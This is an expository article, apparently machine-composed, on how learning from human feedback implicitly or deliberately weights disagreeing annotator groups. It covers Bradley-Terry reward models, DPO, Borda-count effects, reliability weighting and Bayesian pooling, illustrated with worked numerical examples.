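# Weighting the feedback of disagreeing groups when training one AI model

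## What annotators provide and where a group's weight enters

Learning from human feedback means training an AI model on people's judgements of its output. Developers use it mainly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Such a model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents and can then continue almost any passage, whether or not the continuation is helpful. Developers then collect feedback from people and use it to steer the model towards the responses those people prefer. The best-known procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

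The people who give the feedback, known as annotators, often disagree. The annotators for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model for following instructions, agreed with one another about 73% of the time, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). Some of the disagreement is presumably inattention, but the paper notes that the annotators' beliefs, cultural backgrounds and personal histories may also have shaped their answers. Whatever method a developer uses to merge such feedback into one model, each group of annotators has some share of influence over the model's training objective, even if nobody chose that share deliberately. This share is the group's weight.

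### How feedback becomes a model

Annotators provide two main kinds of data, demonstrations and comparisons. A demonstration is an example of the desired behaviour, written for the model to learn from. A comparison is a record of which of two responses to the same prompt an annotator preferred.

OpenAI trained InstructGPT on both demonstrations and comparisons, in three steps. It first trained its GPT-3 model to imitate demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. Annotators then ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI split each ranking into pairs. It used these comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that gives each response a score. Finally, OpenAI adjusted the language model so that its responses scored higher. The result is the policy, meaning the trained system seen as a rule that gives the probability of each response to a prompt.

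Disagreement has different effects in the two kinds of data. A model that fits its demonstrations closely will reproduce them in roughly the proportions in which they occur. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that if half of all people believe a misconception, a developer might want the model to know about it but not to assert it in half of its answers. A reward model gives every response a single score, and training then pushes the policy towards responses with high scores. If annotators split 60 to 40 over a prompt, a model trained on demonstrations will tend to give both answers, while a reward model will favour one of them, and which one depends on how the score is produced.

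Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption about how scores relate to choices. If two responses have scores r₁ and r₂, the chance that an annotator prefers the first is

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

With scores of 2 and 1, the difference is 1 and the chance is 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 0.73. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same chance, because the formula uses only the difference. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the annotator's actual choice, which is 0.31 if that probability was 0.73 and 1.31 if it was 0.27.

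*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) extends the same formula to demonstrations. It treats every piece of feedback as a noisy choice from a set of options. In a comparison, the set is the two options shown to the person. In a demonstration, it is everything the person could have done, so a single demonstration is evidence against many alternatives. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(β × reward), where β, the rationality parameter, measures how reliably the person's feedback follows their preferences. At β = 1 a comparison follows the formula above, and at β = 0 the person chooses at random.

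This also gives a Bayesian way to pool the two kinds of data. The learner starts with a prior, which assigns each candidate reward function a probability of being the right one. It multiplies each prior probability by the probability of the observed choice under that function, then rescales the results to sum to one. Each further demonstration or comparison updates the result in the same way. Jeon and colleagues note that the full calculation is often intractable and that much work therefore uses only the single best-fitting reward function.

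Once there is a reward model, the usual objective for the policy is the average score of its responses minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The penalty matters because the scores are trustworthy only for responses similar to those in the comparison data. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution to this problem: the best policy takes the starting model's probability for each response and multiplies it by e^(score/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty, before rescaling. Read backwards, the same equation gives the score in terms of the policy:

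score = λ × log(policy's probability / starting model's probability) + a constant for the prompt

The constant is the same for both responses in a comparison, so it drops out of the Bradley–Terry formula, leaving a loss that contains only the policy and the starting model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on comparisons with this loss and needs no separate reward model. This simplifies only the computation. Rawat (2026) points out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that DPO inherits the problem of aggregating different people's preferences because it contains no theory of whose preferences count.

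### The weighted objective and a two-group example

Suppose a developer knew how good each response is by each group's own lights, that is, its utility or reward r for that group. The simplest way to combine the groups is a weighted sum:

R(response) = Σ w_g × r_g(response), summed over the groups g

The weights w_g are zero or more and add up to one. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, write the same sum over individuals and justify its form with a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Under certain axioms about rational choice, if society is indifferent whenever every individual is, a social preference has to be a weighted sum of individual utilities. Determining the values of the weights requires a further premise. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) assumes that society treats people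 symmetrically, which makes the weights equal.

Suppose group A makes up 70% of people and group B 30%. The model can give its standard response, worth 0 to both groups, or a new response, worth +1 to each member of A and −4 to each member of B. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical case with this structure. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, US aid for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less. Most users gain slightly, but poorer students lose information they need to afford college.

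If A has weight w, B has 1 − w, and the new response scores

w × 1 + (1 − w) × (−4) = 5w − 4

The weighted total, 5w − 4, is positive only when the majority's weight w is greater than 0.8. If the weights equal the groups' shares of people, 0.7 and 0.3, the total is −0.5 and training favors the standard response. In general, the threshold is the minority's loss divided by the sum of that loss and the majority's gain, which is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8 here. The strength of the drift penalty, λ, does not change the threshold. In the solution that DPO starts from, training multiplies the odds of the new response against the standard one by e^((5w − 4)/λ), which is greater than one exactly when w is greater than 0.8.

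Setting the standard response's reward to zero for both groups is harmless because only differences in reward affect the choice. Treating A's +1 and B's −4 as values on the same scale requires a much larger assumption.

### Four places where a weight enters

**Recruitment.** A developer first weights the groups by choosing whom to ask. Annotator pools are often convenience samples, meaning whoever was easy to reach, as Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) observe in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. It chose them partly for their agreement with its own researchers' rankings, so the screening test also affected whose judgements were included. In the two-group example, a developer who recruits 85 annotators from A and 15 from B, and counts them equally,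 gives A a weight of 0.85. The new response then scores +0.25 and wins.

When every comparison has equal weight, annotators who label more have more influence, and some label far more than others. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that at one stage of Anthropic's early data collection, roughly 20 crowdworkers produced about 80% of the data. Annotators could indicate how strongly they preferred a response, but Anthropic used this only to drop the weakest preferences and gave all other comparisons equal weight. Differences in labeling volume can also shift the balance between groups. If a correctly proportioned pool has 70 annotators from A and 30 from B, but each A annotator labels 20 pairs and each B annotator labels 10, group A supplies 1,400 of the 1,700 labels, a share of 0.82, and the new response wins again.

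**The training loss.** The developer can undo or add to all this when computing the loss. Sana and colleagues use the following form, where N_i is the number of comparisons from annotator i:

total loss = (1/Z) × Σ w_i × (annotator i's summed loss / N_i)

Dividing by N_i gives "one person, one voice", however much work each person did, and in the example it brings A back from 0.82 to 0.70. The multiplier w_i then raises or lowers the weight of particular annotators, and Z, the sum of the multipliers, keeps the total on the same scale. Sana and colleagues set w_i to the annotator's chance of being drawn by lottery for a panel of 145 people that matches American adults, within a tolerance, on seven attributes such as age, education and religion. They also tried drawing one such panel and training only on its members' comparisons. Averaged over all possible draws, the two schemes have the same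 objective, so a developer can reach the same weights by selecting annotators or by weighting the loss.

The multipliers need not be fixed in advance. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) derives a DPO loss from an objective that depends only on the group with the lowest expected reward, so the weight goes to whichever group is doing worst.

A developer can also learn a separate reward model for each group and combine the scores afterwards. *Projection Optimization* (2025) studies a family of combining rules called weighted p-norms, which raise each reward to the power p, take the weighted sum, and then take the p-th root. At p = 1 this is the weighted sum given above. Smaller values of p let low rewards pull the total down further, so a group's influence depends on p as well as on its weight. This approach keeps the weights visible, but the simple version needs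 a new round of training whenever the weights or p change.

Weighting feedback by group also requires a record of each annotator's group. Standard RLHF merges comparisons anonymously, and Sana and colleagues note that public preference datasets rarely include detailed demographic information about annotators.

The arithmetic for recruitment and labels per person equates a group's weight in the objective with its share of the data. This is correct if annotators report utilities as numbers and the model fits them by least squares, because the fit then converges to the average utility, as Siththaranjan and colleagues show. If annotators give comparisons instead, a reward model fitted to the pooled data can weight groups in ways that their shares of the data do not predict.

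### Three questions about one number

A developer might double the training loss for annotators from group B for any of several reasons. B's annotators may answer more consistently, which makes each of their labels better evidence. B's share of the annotators may be only half its share of the public. Or someone may have decided that B has more at stake and should count for more. The code would look the same in all three cases, but the reasons concern different questions and need different support.

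What each group prefers is a question of estimation, which more or better data can answer. To save money, InstructGPT's developers had most comparisons labelled by only one contractor each. With one label per comparison, a developer can rarely tell a careless answer from a considered minority view.

To judge whether a sample of annotators matches the public, researchers have to decide on the target population, the people whose preferences the model should reflect. Ouyang and colleagues tested a related question, whether reward models can predict the choices of annotators they weren't trained on. They divided their annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four at a time. The models predicted the choices of the group left out with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. The small gap is good evidence that the reward models carried over to other contractors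 who had passed the same screening, but weak evidence about the wider public. Ouyang and colleagues describe their team as clearly unrepresentative of the people who will use the models or be affected by them.

How much each group should count is a moral and political question. Even if the figures of +1 and −4 were exact and the sample were a perfect 70 to 30, a developer would still have to decide whether B's weight should be 0.3, more, or less. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that where a text disproportionately affects a minority, developers may want to give that minority's annotators more weight. Better data would not settle whether they are right. Making the moral decision also does not correct a skewed sample. A developer who wants everyone to count equally, but counts each annotator once in a pool of 85 to 15, still gives A a weight of 0.85.

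The main views on how to set the weights answer different questions among these.

| View | Question it mainly answers |
|---|---|
| Weight sources by their reliability | What each group prefers |
| Count everyone's preferences equally | How much each group ought to count |
| Match the population the model serves | Whether the sample matches the public |
| Put the worst-served group first | How much each group ought to count |
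| Use a voting rule in place of strength of preference | How much each group ought to count, and which facts about its preferences may be used |
| Do not combine conflicting groups | None of them directly: it rejects the single model that makes one set of weights necessary |

Some of these views are compatible. A developer could use reliability to estimate the +1 and the −4, correct the sample to 70 and 30, and then count everyone equally. But counting everyone equally and putting the worst-served group first are competing answers to the same question, so the developer has to choose between them when they lead to different responses.

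## How a pooled reward model weights groups when nobody sets the weights

Developers usually train a reward model as if all its annotators were one person. As *PEBS* (2026) describes, they fit a single Bradley–Terry model to everyone's comparisons and drop the record of who made each one. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) also uses the Bradley–Terry loss to train reward models on preference data from diverse sources, although its subject is how to weight the examples.

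Nobody chooses group weights in such a fit, but it contains them all the same. In the two-group example, group A (70% of annotators) values the new response at +1 and group B (30%) at −4, relative to the standard one. Suppose that everyone answers as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts and labels the same number of pairs. An annotator from A then chooses the new response with probability 0.731, and an annotator from B with probability 0.018. Across the pool, the new response's share of the choices is

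0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.018 = 0.517

The fitted scores reproduce this 51.7% by rating the new response about 0.07 higher than the standard one. Training then pushes the policy towards the new response, even though its average utility is −0.5.

The size of B's loss barely affects the pooled result. If B valued the new response at −400, its annotators would practically never choose it, yet the pooled share would fall only from 51.7% to 51.2%. *The Sign Estimator* analyses a case of the same form and notes that the pooled fit can still favour the new response however large the minority's loss becomes. At B's original valuation, average utility favours the new response only if A's share is above 0.8, but the pooled fit favours it once A's share exceeds 0.68. Between those two shares, the pooled fit picks the response that leaves people worse off on average.

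More consistent annotators would not help. The calculation above uses a rationality parameter of 1. At 0.5, annotators answer more randomly, the two probabilities become 0.622 and 0.119, and the new response gets 47.1% and loses. If annotators never made a mistake, it would get 70%. The utilities are the same in all three cases. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the same sensitivity in DPO, where changing only how noisily annotators choose reverses the ranking of two responses.

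### Pooled training ranks responses by Borda count

When a prompt has more than two responses, a pooled Bradley–Terry fit ranks them by Borda count, as Siththaranjan and colleagues proved in 2023. A response's Borda count is the average probability that an annotator prefers it to another of the responses. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model flexible enough to give any response any score.

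When the loss is at its minimum, no small change to any response's score can reduce it further. Leaving aside the small penalty on large scores that the full proof includes, this means that each response's predicted wins, added up over all opponents, equal its wins in the data. Now suppose that response a wins more often than response b in the data but has a score no higher than b's. The scores would then predict no more wins for a than for b against any third response, and they would predict that a beats b at most half the time. So a's predicted total could not exceed b's, which contradicts the data. Response a must therefore have the higher score.

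This also applies to DPO. Shirali and colleagues show that with enough data, the ratio of the trained policy's probability to the starting model's probability follows the same Borda order.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also restate the result in terms of percentiles. If people choose without error, a response's Borda count is its average percentile across each person's own ranking. Percentiles record the order of responses but not how much better one is than another, so a response that would ruin someone has the same percentile as one that would mildly annoy them if each comes last. In the college-aid example, telling students about the Pell Grant has the higher average utility but the lower Borda count, so a model fitted to pooled comparisons favours leaving the information out.

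A small synthetic test in the same paper agrees with the theorem. The options are numbers from 0 to 1, and everyone values an option below 0.8 at its own number. Half the people value an option of 0.8 or more at twice its number, and the other half value it at zero. The average value keeps rising past 0.8, but the Borda count drops there, and the learned scores follow the Borda count closely.

A developer might deliberately choose Borda count, a well-studied voting rule, but in pooled training it results from the loss function even if nobody chose it. Pooled training therefore also has the rule's known weaknesses, including the incentive it can give annotators to misreport their preferences. More generally, An and Du (2026) argue in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that the training objectives used in preference learning can amount to a particular voting rule even when the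 designers mean to stay neutral.

### The result depends on which responses people compare

A response's Borda count is an average over its opponents, so it changes when the opponents change. Suppose 55% of annotators rank three responses a, b, c from best to worst, the other 45% rank them b, c, a, and nobody makes mistakes. The table shows how often each response wins.

| Response | Against a | Against b | Against c | Average |
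|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| b | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| c | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

If the developer samples all three responses equally often, b has the highest average and gets the highest score. If the developer leaves c out, a beats b by 55 to 45. Including c changes the winner from the larger group's favourite to the smaller group's, even though c is nobody's favourite, everyone ranks it below b, and no annotator has changed their mind. If a and b are equally common, b scores highest once c makes up more than a tenth of the sampled responses.

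The problem remains even with unlimited comparisons of the same kind. In an example from Shirali and colleagues with two equally large groups, raising a third response's share of the sample from 2% to 4% reverses DPO's ranking of the other two responses.

They also looked for the effect in public opinion. Using 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys, they grouped respondents by political leaning, estimated how much each group valued each answer, and calculated the Borda rankings. Sampling the options unevenly could reorder the ranking for 306 questions (20%) and change the top answer for 136, while the ranking held for the other 80%. In half of the 306 cases, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough to change the order. The 20% figure does not carry over to chatbot responses, because it comes from survey answers and from values inferred using a model of choice.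 The result does show that real groups' preferences are often close enough for sampling to decide the order.

Sampling is likely to be uneven when language models generate the responses, because many of the responses may be near-copies expressing the same answer, according to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026). *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proves that the standard fit is not robust to adding such copies. In the three-response example, a wins when c makes up 8% of the sample. If the developer adds a reworded version of c and samples it as often as the original, the two together make up about 15%, and b wins.

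The same averaging can favour a compromise that few people much want. Shirali and colleagues describe three equally large groups judging summaries. The first strongly prefers long summaries, the second strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones. Long and short summaries tie for the highest average utility, but medium ones have the highest Borda count. They narrowly beat long summaries because the second and third groups prefer them, and narrowly beat short summaries because the first and third groups do.

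### Why strong preferences count for less

The Borda result gives the order of the responses without saying how much weight each person had. *The Sign Estimator* supplies a formula for that. It describes each response by a list of numerical features and each person by a list v of how much they value those features, so that utility is a weighted sum. Its first proposition is that the pooled fit recovers, up to an overall scale,

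average over people of w(v) × v, where w(v) = average over pairs of p × (1 − p)

Here p is the chance that the person picks the first response of a pair, and w(v) is the person's implicit weight. If w were the same for everyone, the fit would recover average utility. The formula depends on the assumption that, across the pairs annotators see, the differences in features between the two responses follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution centred on zero. Real response pairs may not, so the numbers below are illustrations of the mechanism, not measurements.

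The quantity p × (1 − p) is the variance of a person's choice. It is largest, at 0.25, when the person chooses each response half the time. It falls to about 0.20 when they choose one response 73% of the time, and to about 0.02 at 98%. People who are nearly certain of their choices therefore get low weights.

We can measure the strength of a person's preferences by the standard deviation, across pairs, of the utility difference between the two responses. Averaging p × (1 − p) over the bell curve of these differences gives a weight of about 0.21 for a person with strength 1 and about 0.09 for a person with strength 4, so the person who cares four times as much gets less than half the weight.

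This happens because a comparison records which response a person prefers but not by how much. The strength of a preference shows only in how consistently the person chooses, and that can't exceed 100%. When the utility difference between two responses grows from 1 to 4, the chance of choosing the better one rises from 73% to 98%, but a further increase to 40 adds only 2 percentage points. As a result, someone who stands to lose a great deal produces almost the same data as someone who stands to lose ten times more.

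*The Sign Estimator* goes further and claims that, in the limit, the fit ignores the people who care most, but its own formula does not support this. Although a person's weight shrinks towards zero, at roughly 0.4 divided by the strength of their preference, the formula multiplies that weight by v, which grows in proportion to that strength. The person's total influence is about 0.21 at strength 1 and 0.36 at strength 4, and it levels off near 0.4, so people with very strong preferences have about twice the influence of a person with strength 1.

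If groups A and B always want opposite things, with strengths of 1 and 4, the formula gives A a total weight of 0.7 × 0.207 = 0.145 and B 0.3 × 0.091 = 0.027. A supplies 70% of the labels but has 84% of the combined weight, which is above the 80% threshold at which the weighted objective switches to the new response.

Whether the discount is a fault depends on the case. Siththaranjan and colleagues consider it harmful to the low-income students, but they also warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The discount applies equally to a minority with a lot to lose and to a few fanatics, because the two groups' comparisons look the same.

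### People who label more count for more

Theoretical descriptions of pooled training often count each annotator once. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), for example, defines the pooled chance that one response beats another as a plain average over annotators. But the loss that developers minimise is normally a sum over comparisons, so annotators who label more comparisons get more weight.

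A difference in how many labels each person supplies can decide the outcome by itself. Suppose 60% of the annotators are in group A and 40% are in group B. If everyone labels the same number of pairs, the new response gets 44.6% of the choices and loses. If A's annotators each label twice as many pairs as B's, they supply 75% of the labels, and the new response wins with 55.3%. The annotators' preferences and the number of people in each group are the same in both cases.

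Sana and colleagues remove this effect by dividing each annotator's loss by the number of comparisons that annotator made. However, this makes the reward model more sensitive to careless labels from people who made few comparisons. If someone made only two, each label carries half of that person's weight, so a single careless click can have a large influence.

Dividing by label counts also falls short of "one person, one voice". Label volume multiplies the implicit weight that comes from strength of preference, and the division removes only the effect of volume. In the 70 to 30 pool with strengths of 1 and 4, if A's annotators label 20 pairs each and B's label 10 each, A's share of the total weight is 0.91. Dividing by label counts lowers it to 0.84. To lower it to 0.70, A's share of the annotators, the developer would also have to undo the discount on strong preferences, which *The Sign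 Estimator* proposes a different loss to do.

Dividing by label counts requires no demographic data, but it requires an identifier for each annotator, which some public datasets lack. *Whose Gold?* (2026) notes that HelpSteer2, a public dataset of rated responses, contains only aggregated scores and no annotator identities. Anyone who trains on those scores has to accept whatever balance of labels went into them.

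### How far the default can be defended

Pooling needs only one model and one loss, and the developer never has to ask annotators about their income, religion or politics. Where people want the same things, it also makes sensible use of the data, because every label is evidence about the same preferences. Splitting the data among too many models can make the results worse. In the simulations of *The Sign Estimator*, an algorithm that sorted annotators into two segments and fitted a reward model to each did better than pooling. Its results got worse with three or five segments, possibly because each model had less data to learn from.

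Pooled training also has a theoretical defence. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it ranks responses by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent between responses and have the same distribution for every response, and if that distribution meets a mild condition on its shape. People can then disagree by any amount, provided that no response is more divisive than another. Small differences in utility are harmless too, because the Bradley–Terry curve is almost straight near 50%, so averaging probabilities there is nearly the same as averaging utilities. This is why the noisier annotators in the two-group example led to the better answer. Shirali and colleagues point out that the approximation fails when preferences vary widely between people.

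Simulations suggest that a pooled reward model with default weights orders about nine pairs of responses in ten correctly. Shirali and colleagues relabelled a public dataset of chatbot responses with three invented types of user, who differed only in whether they preferred long, short or medium-length text. A pooled reward model agreed with the average reward on 89.6% of test pairs, compared with 93.9% for a method that used labels from all three types on every pair. DPO's agreement was 67.4% with pooled data and 71.7% with the fuller labels, so most of its errors had causes other than pooling. *The Sign Estimator* used 200 simulated personas, built from interviews with Americans, and found that the pooled fit disagreed with their average utility on about 12% of pairs.

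The defence weakens as the annotators become more varied. *PrefMoE* (2026) used simulated control tasks to compare a single preference model with one that routes comparisons to several specialised parts, keeping the total number of comparisons the same throughout. The two models performed almost equally with 10 fairly similar annotators, but the single model did much worse than the other with 100.

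Good aggregate results can also conceal disagreement. *Whose Gold?* compared crowdworkers with screened experts who had labelled the same 10,461 pairs of responses. The two pools disagreed substantially about individual pairs, but their labels produced the same ranking of the six models that had written the responses. Six is a small number of models, though, and the paper estimates that the same amount of disagreement would reorder a ranking of ten models with a probability of 0.86. Similarly, a pooled reward model can predict most choices well and still be wrong on the prompts where one group has far more at stake. Its single score doesn't show whether people disagreed, so it can be over-confident on those prompts.

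An experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrates this with human labels. They used Anthropic's public dataset, in which annotators judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They tested the reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness half preferred the harmful answer for 3.7% of these prompts, and one trained on both halves preferred it for 25.1%. On helpfulness, the pooled model was 68.2% accurate, compared with 72.6% for a model trained only on the helpfulness half, so the damage was concentrated on prompts where the two standards conflict. The two halves reflect different instructions, not different groups of people, but training combined them in the same way, with no record of which standard each label followed.

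## The view that sources should be weighted by their reliability

In pooled training, a group's weight is a side effect of how many of its members label, how much they label and how consistently they choose. One view is that developers who set weights deliberately should weight each source by how much they can learn from it about what people want. On this view, careful annotators should have more influence because their answers are better evidence than those of careless annotators.

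The argument for weighting sources by reliability is statistical. It assumes that one correct reward function scores every response and that each piece of feedback is a noisy measurement of that score. Equal weights then waste information when some sources are noisier than others. If ten careful annotators each rate a response with an error variance of 1, and ten careless ones each rate it with an error variance of 9, the plain average of all twenty ratings has an error variance of 0.25. Discarding the careless ratings lowers it to 0.10, and weighting each rating by one over its variance lowers it to 0.09. These weights follow from the aim of minimising error and involve no judgement about fairness.

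### How Bayesian pooling sets the weights

Comparisons and demonstrations are choices, not numerical ratings, so Bayesian pooling relies on the reward-rational choice model of Jeon and colleagues. Written out in full, the probability that a person with reward function r picks option c is

P(c | r) = e^(β × r(c)) / Σ e^(β × r(c′)), summed over all the options c′

where β is the rationality parameter. If the pieces of feedback are independent of one another once the reward function is fixed, the posterior is

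P(r | feedback) ∝ P(r) × P(c₁ | r, β₁) × P(c₂ | r, β₂) × …

Each piece of feedback has its own β and its own set of options, and the formula has no separate term for a source's weight. A piece of feedback shifts the posterior towards one reward function over another only if it was more probable under the first. Feedback with a β of 0 is equally probable under every reward function, so it doesn't change the posterior.

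A small example shows how much a single label can change the odds between two candidate reward functions. Suppose there are ten possible responses. The first candidate gives response x a score of 2 and everything else 0, while the second gives response y a score of 2 and everything else 0. At β = 1, a demonstration of x has a probability of 0.45 under the first candidate and 0.06 under the second, so it multiplies the odds on the first by 7.4. A comparison in which the annotator prefers x to y has the same effect, but one in which the annotator prefers x to some third response multiplies the odds by only 1.8. The demonstration is useful because the developer did not have to know in advance which pair to ask about. If good demonstrations are hard to produce and their β is only 0.1, the demonstration's multiplier falls to 1.2.

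The same formula covers behaviour that people do not intend as feedback. Jeon and colleagues treat switching a robot off as choosing to stop it rather than let it carry on, so the decision is evidence that the robot's next actions had a low reward. The developer has to specify the options the person was choosing from. This is risky for demonstrations, because the assumed options include answers that never occurred to the annotator.

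### Combining demonstrations with comparisons

In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), Bıyık, Losey and colleagues applied this kind of pooling to robots. Their method, DemPref, scores a robot's movement by a weighted sum of known features, such as distance from an obstacle, and learns the weights. It starts with a flat prior over the weights, forms a rough estimate from demonstrations, and refines that estimate with comparisons.

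DemPref chooses each comparison for its expected information gain, which is the learner's uncertainty about which option the person will pick minus the person's own expected uncertainty when picking. A good question is therefore one the person can answer easily but whose answer the learner can't predict. If two movements look the same to the person, the answer gives no information, however unpredictable it is. Bıyık and colleagues prove that collecting the demonstrations first gives at least as much information as collecting them last. Bayes' rule gives the same posterior in either order, but early demonstrations let the learner choose better questions.

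In simulations, DemPref learned as accurately from one demonstration and 10 comparisons as from 30 comparisons alone in a driving task, 35 in a spacecraft-landing task and 20 with a Fetch robot arm. More demonstrations did not always help. With the Fetch arm, three gave worse results than one, though better results than none. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of demonstrating the task well, which meant several poor demonstrations concentrated the prior further from the true reward. This happened even though they set β for demonstrations at just 0.02, while their formula for comparisons implicitly uses 1.

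Fifteen people then trained a physical Fetch arm in two ways, with five demonstrations alone and with one demonstration plus 15 comparisons. They thought the robot did the task better with the second method, and they preferred that method, but they did not find it significantly easier to use. Many had struggled to steer the arm, so demonstrations were an especially poor source in this study.

Computing the full posterior has become easier for comparisons. With demonstrations, the learner must work out what an ideal demonstrator would have done under each candidate reward function, which can take hours in a complex task. With comparisons, it only has to add up the scores that each function gives the recorded behaviour. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, used this shortcut to draw 100,000 reward functions from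 a posterior for Atari video games in five minutes on a laptop. They kept all but the last layer of the reward network fixed, so the posterior covers uncertainty about how to weigh the features the network had learned, but not about the features themselves.

### When the rationality parameter is wrong

Since β controls how far each source moves the posterior, a wrong value gives that source the wrong weight. Researchers have often used the same default value, usually 1, for every type of feedback. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested how much this harms reward learning in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*.

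Their main test used a 10-by-10 grid of coloured tiles, and the learner had to infer the value of each of four colours. Simulated people gave demonstrations, comparisons or emergency stops. The learner either assumed β = 1, used the true β, or estimated β from a calibration round in which the simulated person gave feedback for four reward functions the learner already knew. When the feedback was much noisier than β = 1 implies, estimating β gave far better results than assuming β = 1 and nearly matched using the true β. When the feedback was more reliable than β = 1 implies, assuming β = 1 did little harm.

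Ghosal and colleagues explain why overestimating β is worse than underestimating it. If a person never makes mistakes, the true reward function remains among the best fits whatever β the learner assumes. If the person does make a mistake, its probability under the true reward function shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises. For example, if an annotator picks a response whose reward is 1 lower than the alternative's, that choice has a probability of 0.27 at β = 1, 0.007 at β = 5 and 0.00005 at β = 10. A single mistake can therefore nearly rule out the true reward function when the assumed β is high, whereas a low β mostly slows learning.

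Estimating β also helped with some systematic errors that the choice model does not describe. One set of simulated people paid too much attention both to immediate rewards and to the most intense moments. For them, regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the estimated β, and 0.05 when the learner had an exact model of the bias, on a scale where 0 is as good as knowing the true reward and 1 is no better than acting at random. But β is a single number for noise and cannot represent every kind of error. Estimating it made no difference for simulated people who were too optimistic about what would happen.

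The best type of feedback to ask for also depends on β. In simulations, Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations were most informative early on and comparisons later. Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons were more informative than demonstrations when people were very noisy, even with the same β for both. A person acting almost at random can produce a huge number of different demonstrations, most of them irrelevant to what the learner needs to know, while a comparison limits the choice to two informative options. In one simulation, the true β was 0.1 for demonstrations and 10 for comparisons, and a learner that assumed 1 for both performed worse, mainly because it asked for the wrong type of feedback.

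The evidence from real people is limited. Seven participants each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five assigned reward functions. The demonstrations were deliberately difficult, since participants had to steer a marker under time pressure and it kept sliding when they gave no instruction. Estimating β improved what the learner inferred from demonstrations (p = 0.02) and from a mixture of demonstrations and comparisons that the learner chose (p = 0.0001). It made no significant difference for comparisons alone (p = 0.34), which participants answered almost perfectly.

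The calibration round required the researchers to know the right answers, which they did because they had told participants which reward function to pursue. Annotators who judge chatbot responses bring their own preferences, which makes β much harder to estimate. The choice formula contains β only in the product β × reward, so someone with a β of 3 who prefers a response by a reward gap of 1 chooses it 95% of the time, as does someone with a β of 1 who prefers it by a gap of 3. A developer who gives consistent annotators more weight may therefore be favoring people with strong preferences, and one who discards inconsistent annotators may be discarding people who find the two responses about equally good.

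### Judging annotators by their agreement with others

When the right answers aren't known, developers can judge each annotator against the others. The statisticians Dawid and Skene published the classic method for estimating observers' error rates this way in 1979. The computer starts with a guess at the answers, for instance by majority vote, and measures how often each observer agrees with it. It then estimates the answers again, giving the more accurate observers more weight, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing. When annotators make comparisons, developers can estimate a set of scores instead of right answers and give each annotator their own β. OpenAI's screening test for the InstructGPT contractors was similar but cruder, since applicants who failed got a weight of zero.

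Weighting people by their reliability works well if they make their mistakes independently. If nine of ten annotators agree about which of two summaries contains a factual error, the tenth probably missed it, and an annotator who often disagrees with the rest in this way deserves less trust.

This method cannot distinguish a group with different values from a group that keeps making the same mistake. Suppose that 70 annotators from group A and 30 from group B label many pairs of responses. The groups agree on 80% of the pairs and prefer opposite answers on the other 20%, and everyone mislabels 5% of pairs by accident. On the disputed pairs, the majority vote almost always gives A's answer. Annotators from A therefore match the estimated truth 95% of the time, while those from B match it only 77% of the time. The best weight for a vote of known accuracy is log(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)), which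 is 2.94 for A's annotators and 1.21 for B's. Group B's share of the total weight falls from 30% to 15%, although its annotators were as careful as A's. Further rounds of weighting would not correct this, because the new weights produce the same answers on the disputed pairs.

The lower weight also applies to pairs on which the two groups agree, where B's labels are just as good as A's. How much a developer should worry about this depends on how much of the disagreement in practice is error, which is an empirical question.

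### What happens when two groups want opposite things

The posterior formula shows exactly how Bayesian pooling treats a conflict of values. Suppose the developer considers two candidate reward functions. Under the first, the new response is better than the standard one by d, and under the second it is worse by d. An annotator who chooses the new response does something that has probability 1 / (1 + e^−βd) under the first candidate and 1 / (1 + e^βd) under the second. The ratio of these two numbers is e^βd. A vote for the new response therefore adds βd to the logarithm of the odds on the first candidate, and a vote against it subtracts βd. Over all groups g,

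log posterior odds = log prior odds + Σ β_g × d × (g's votes for − g's votes against)

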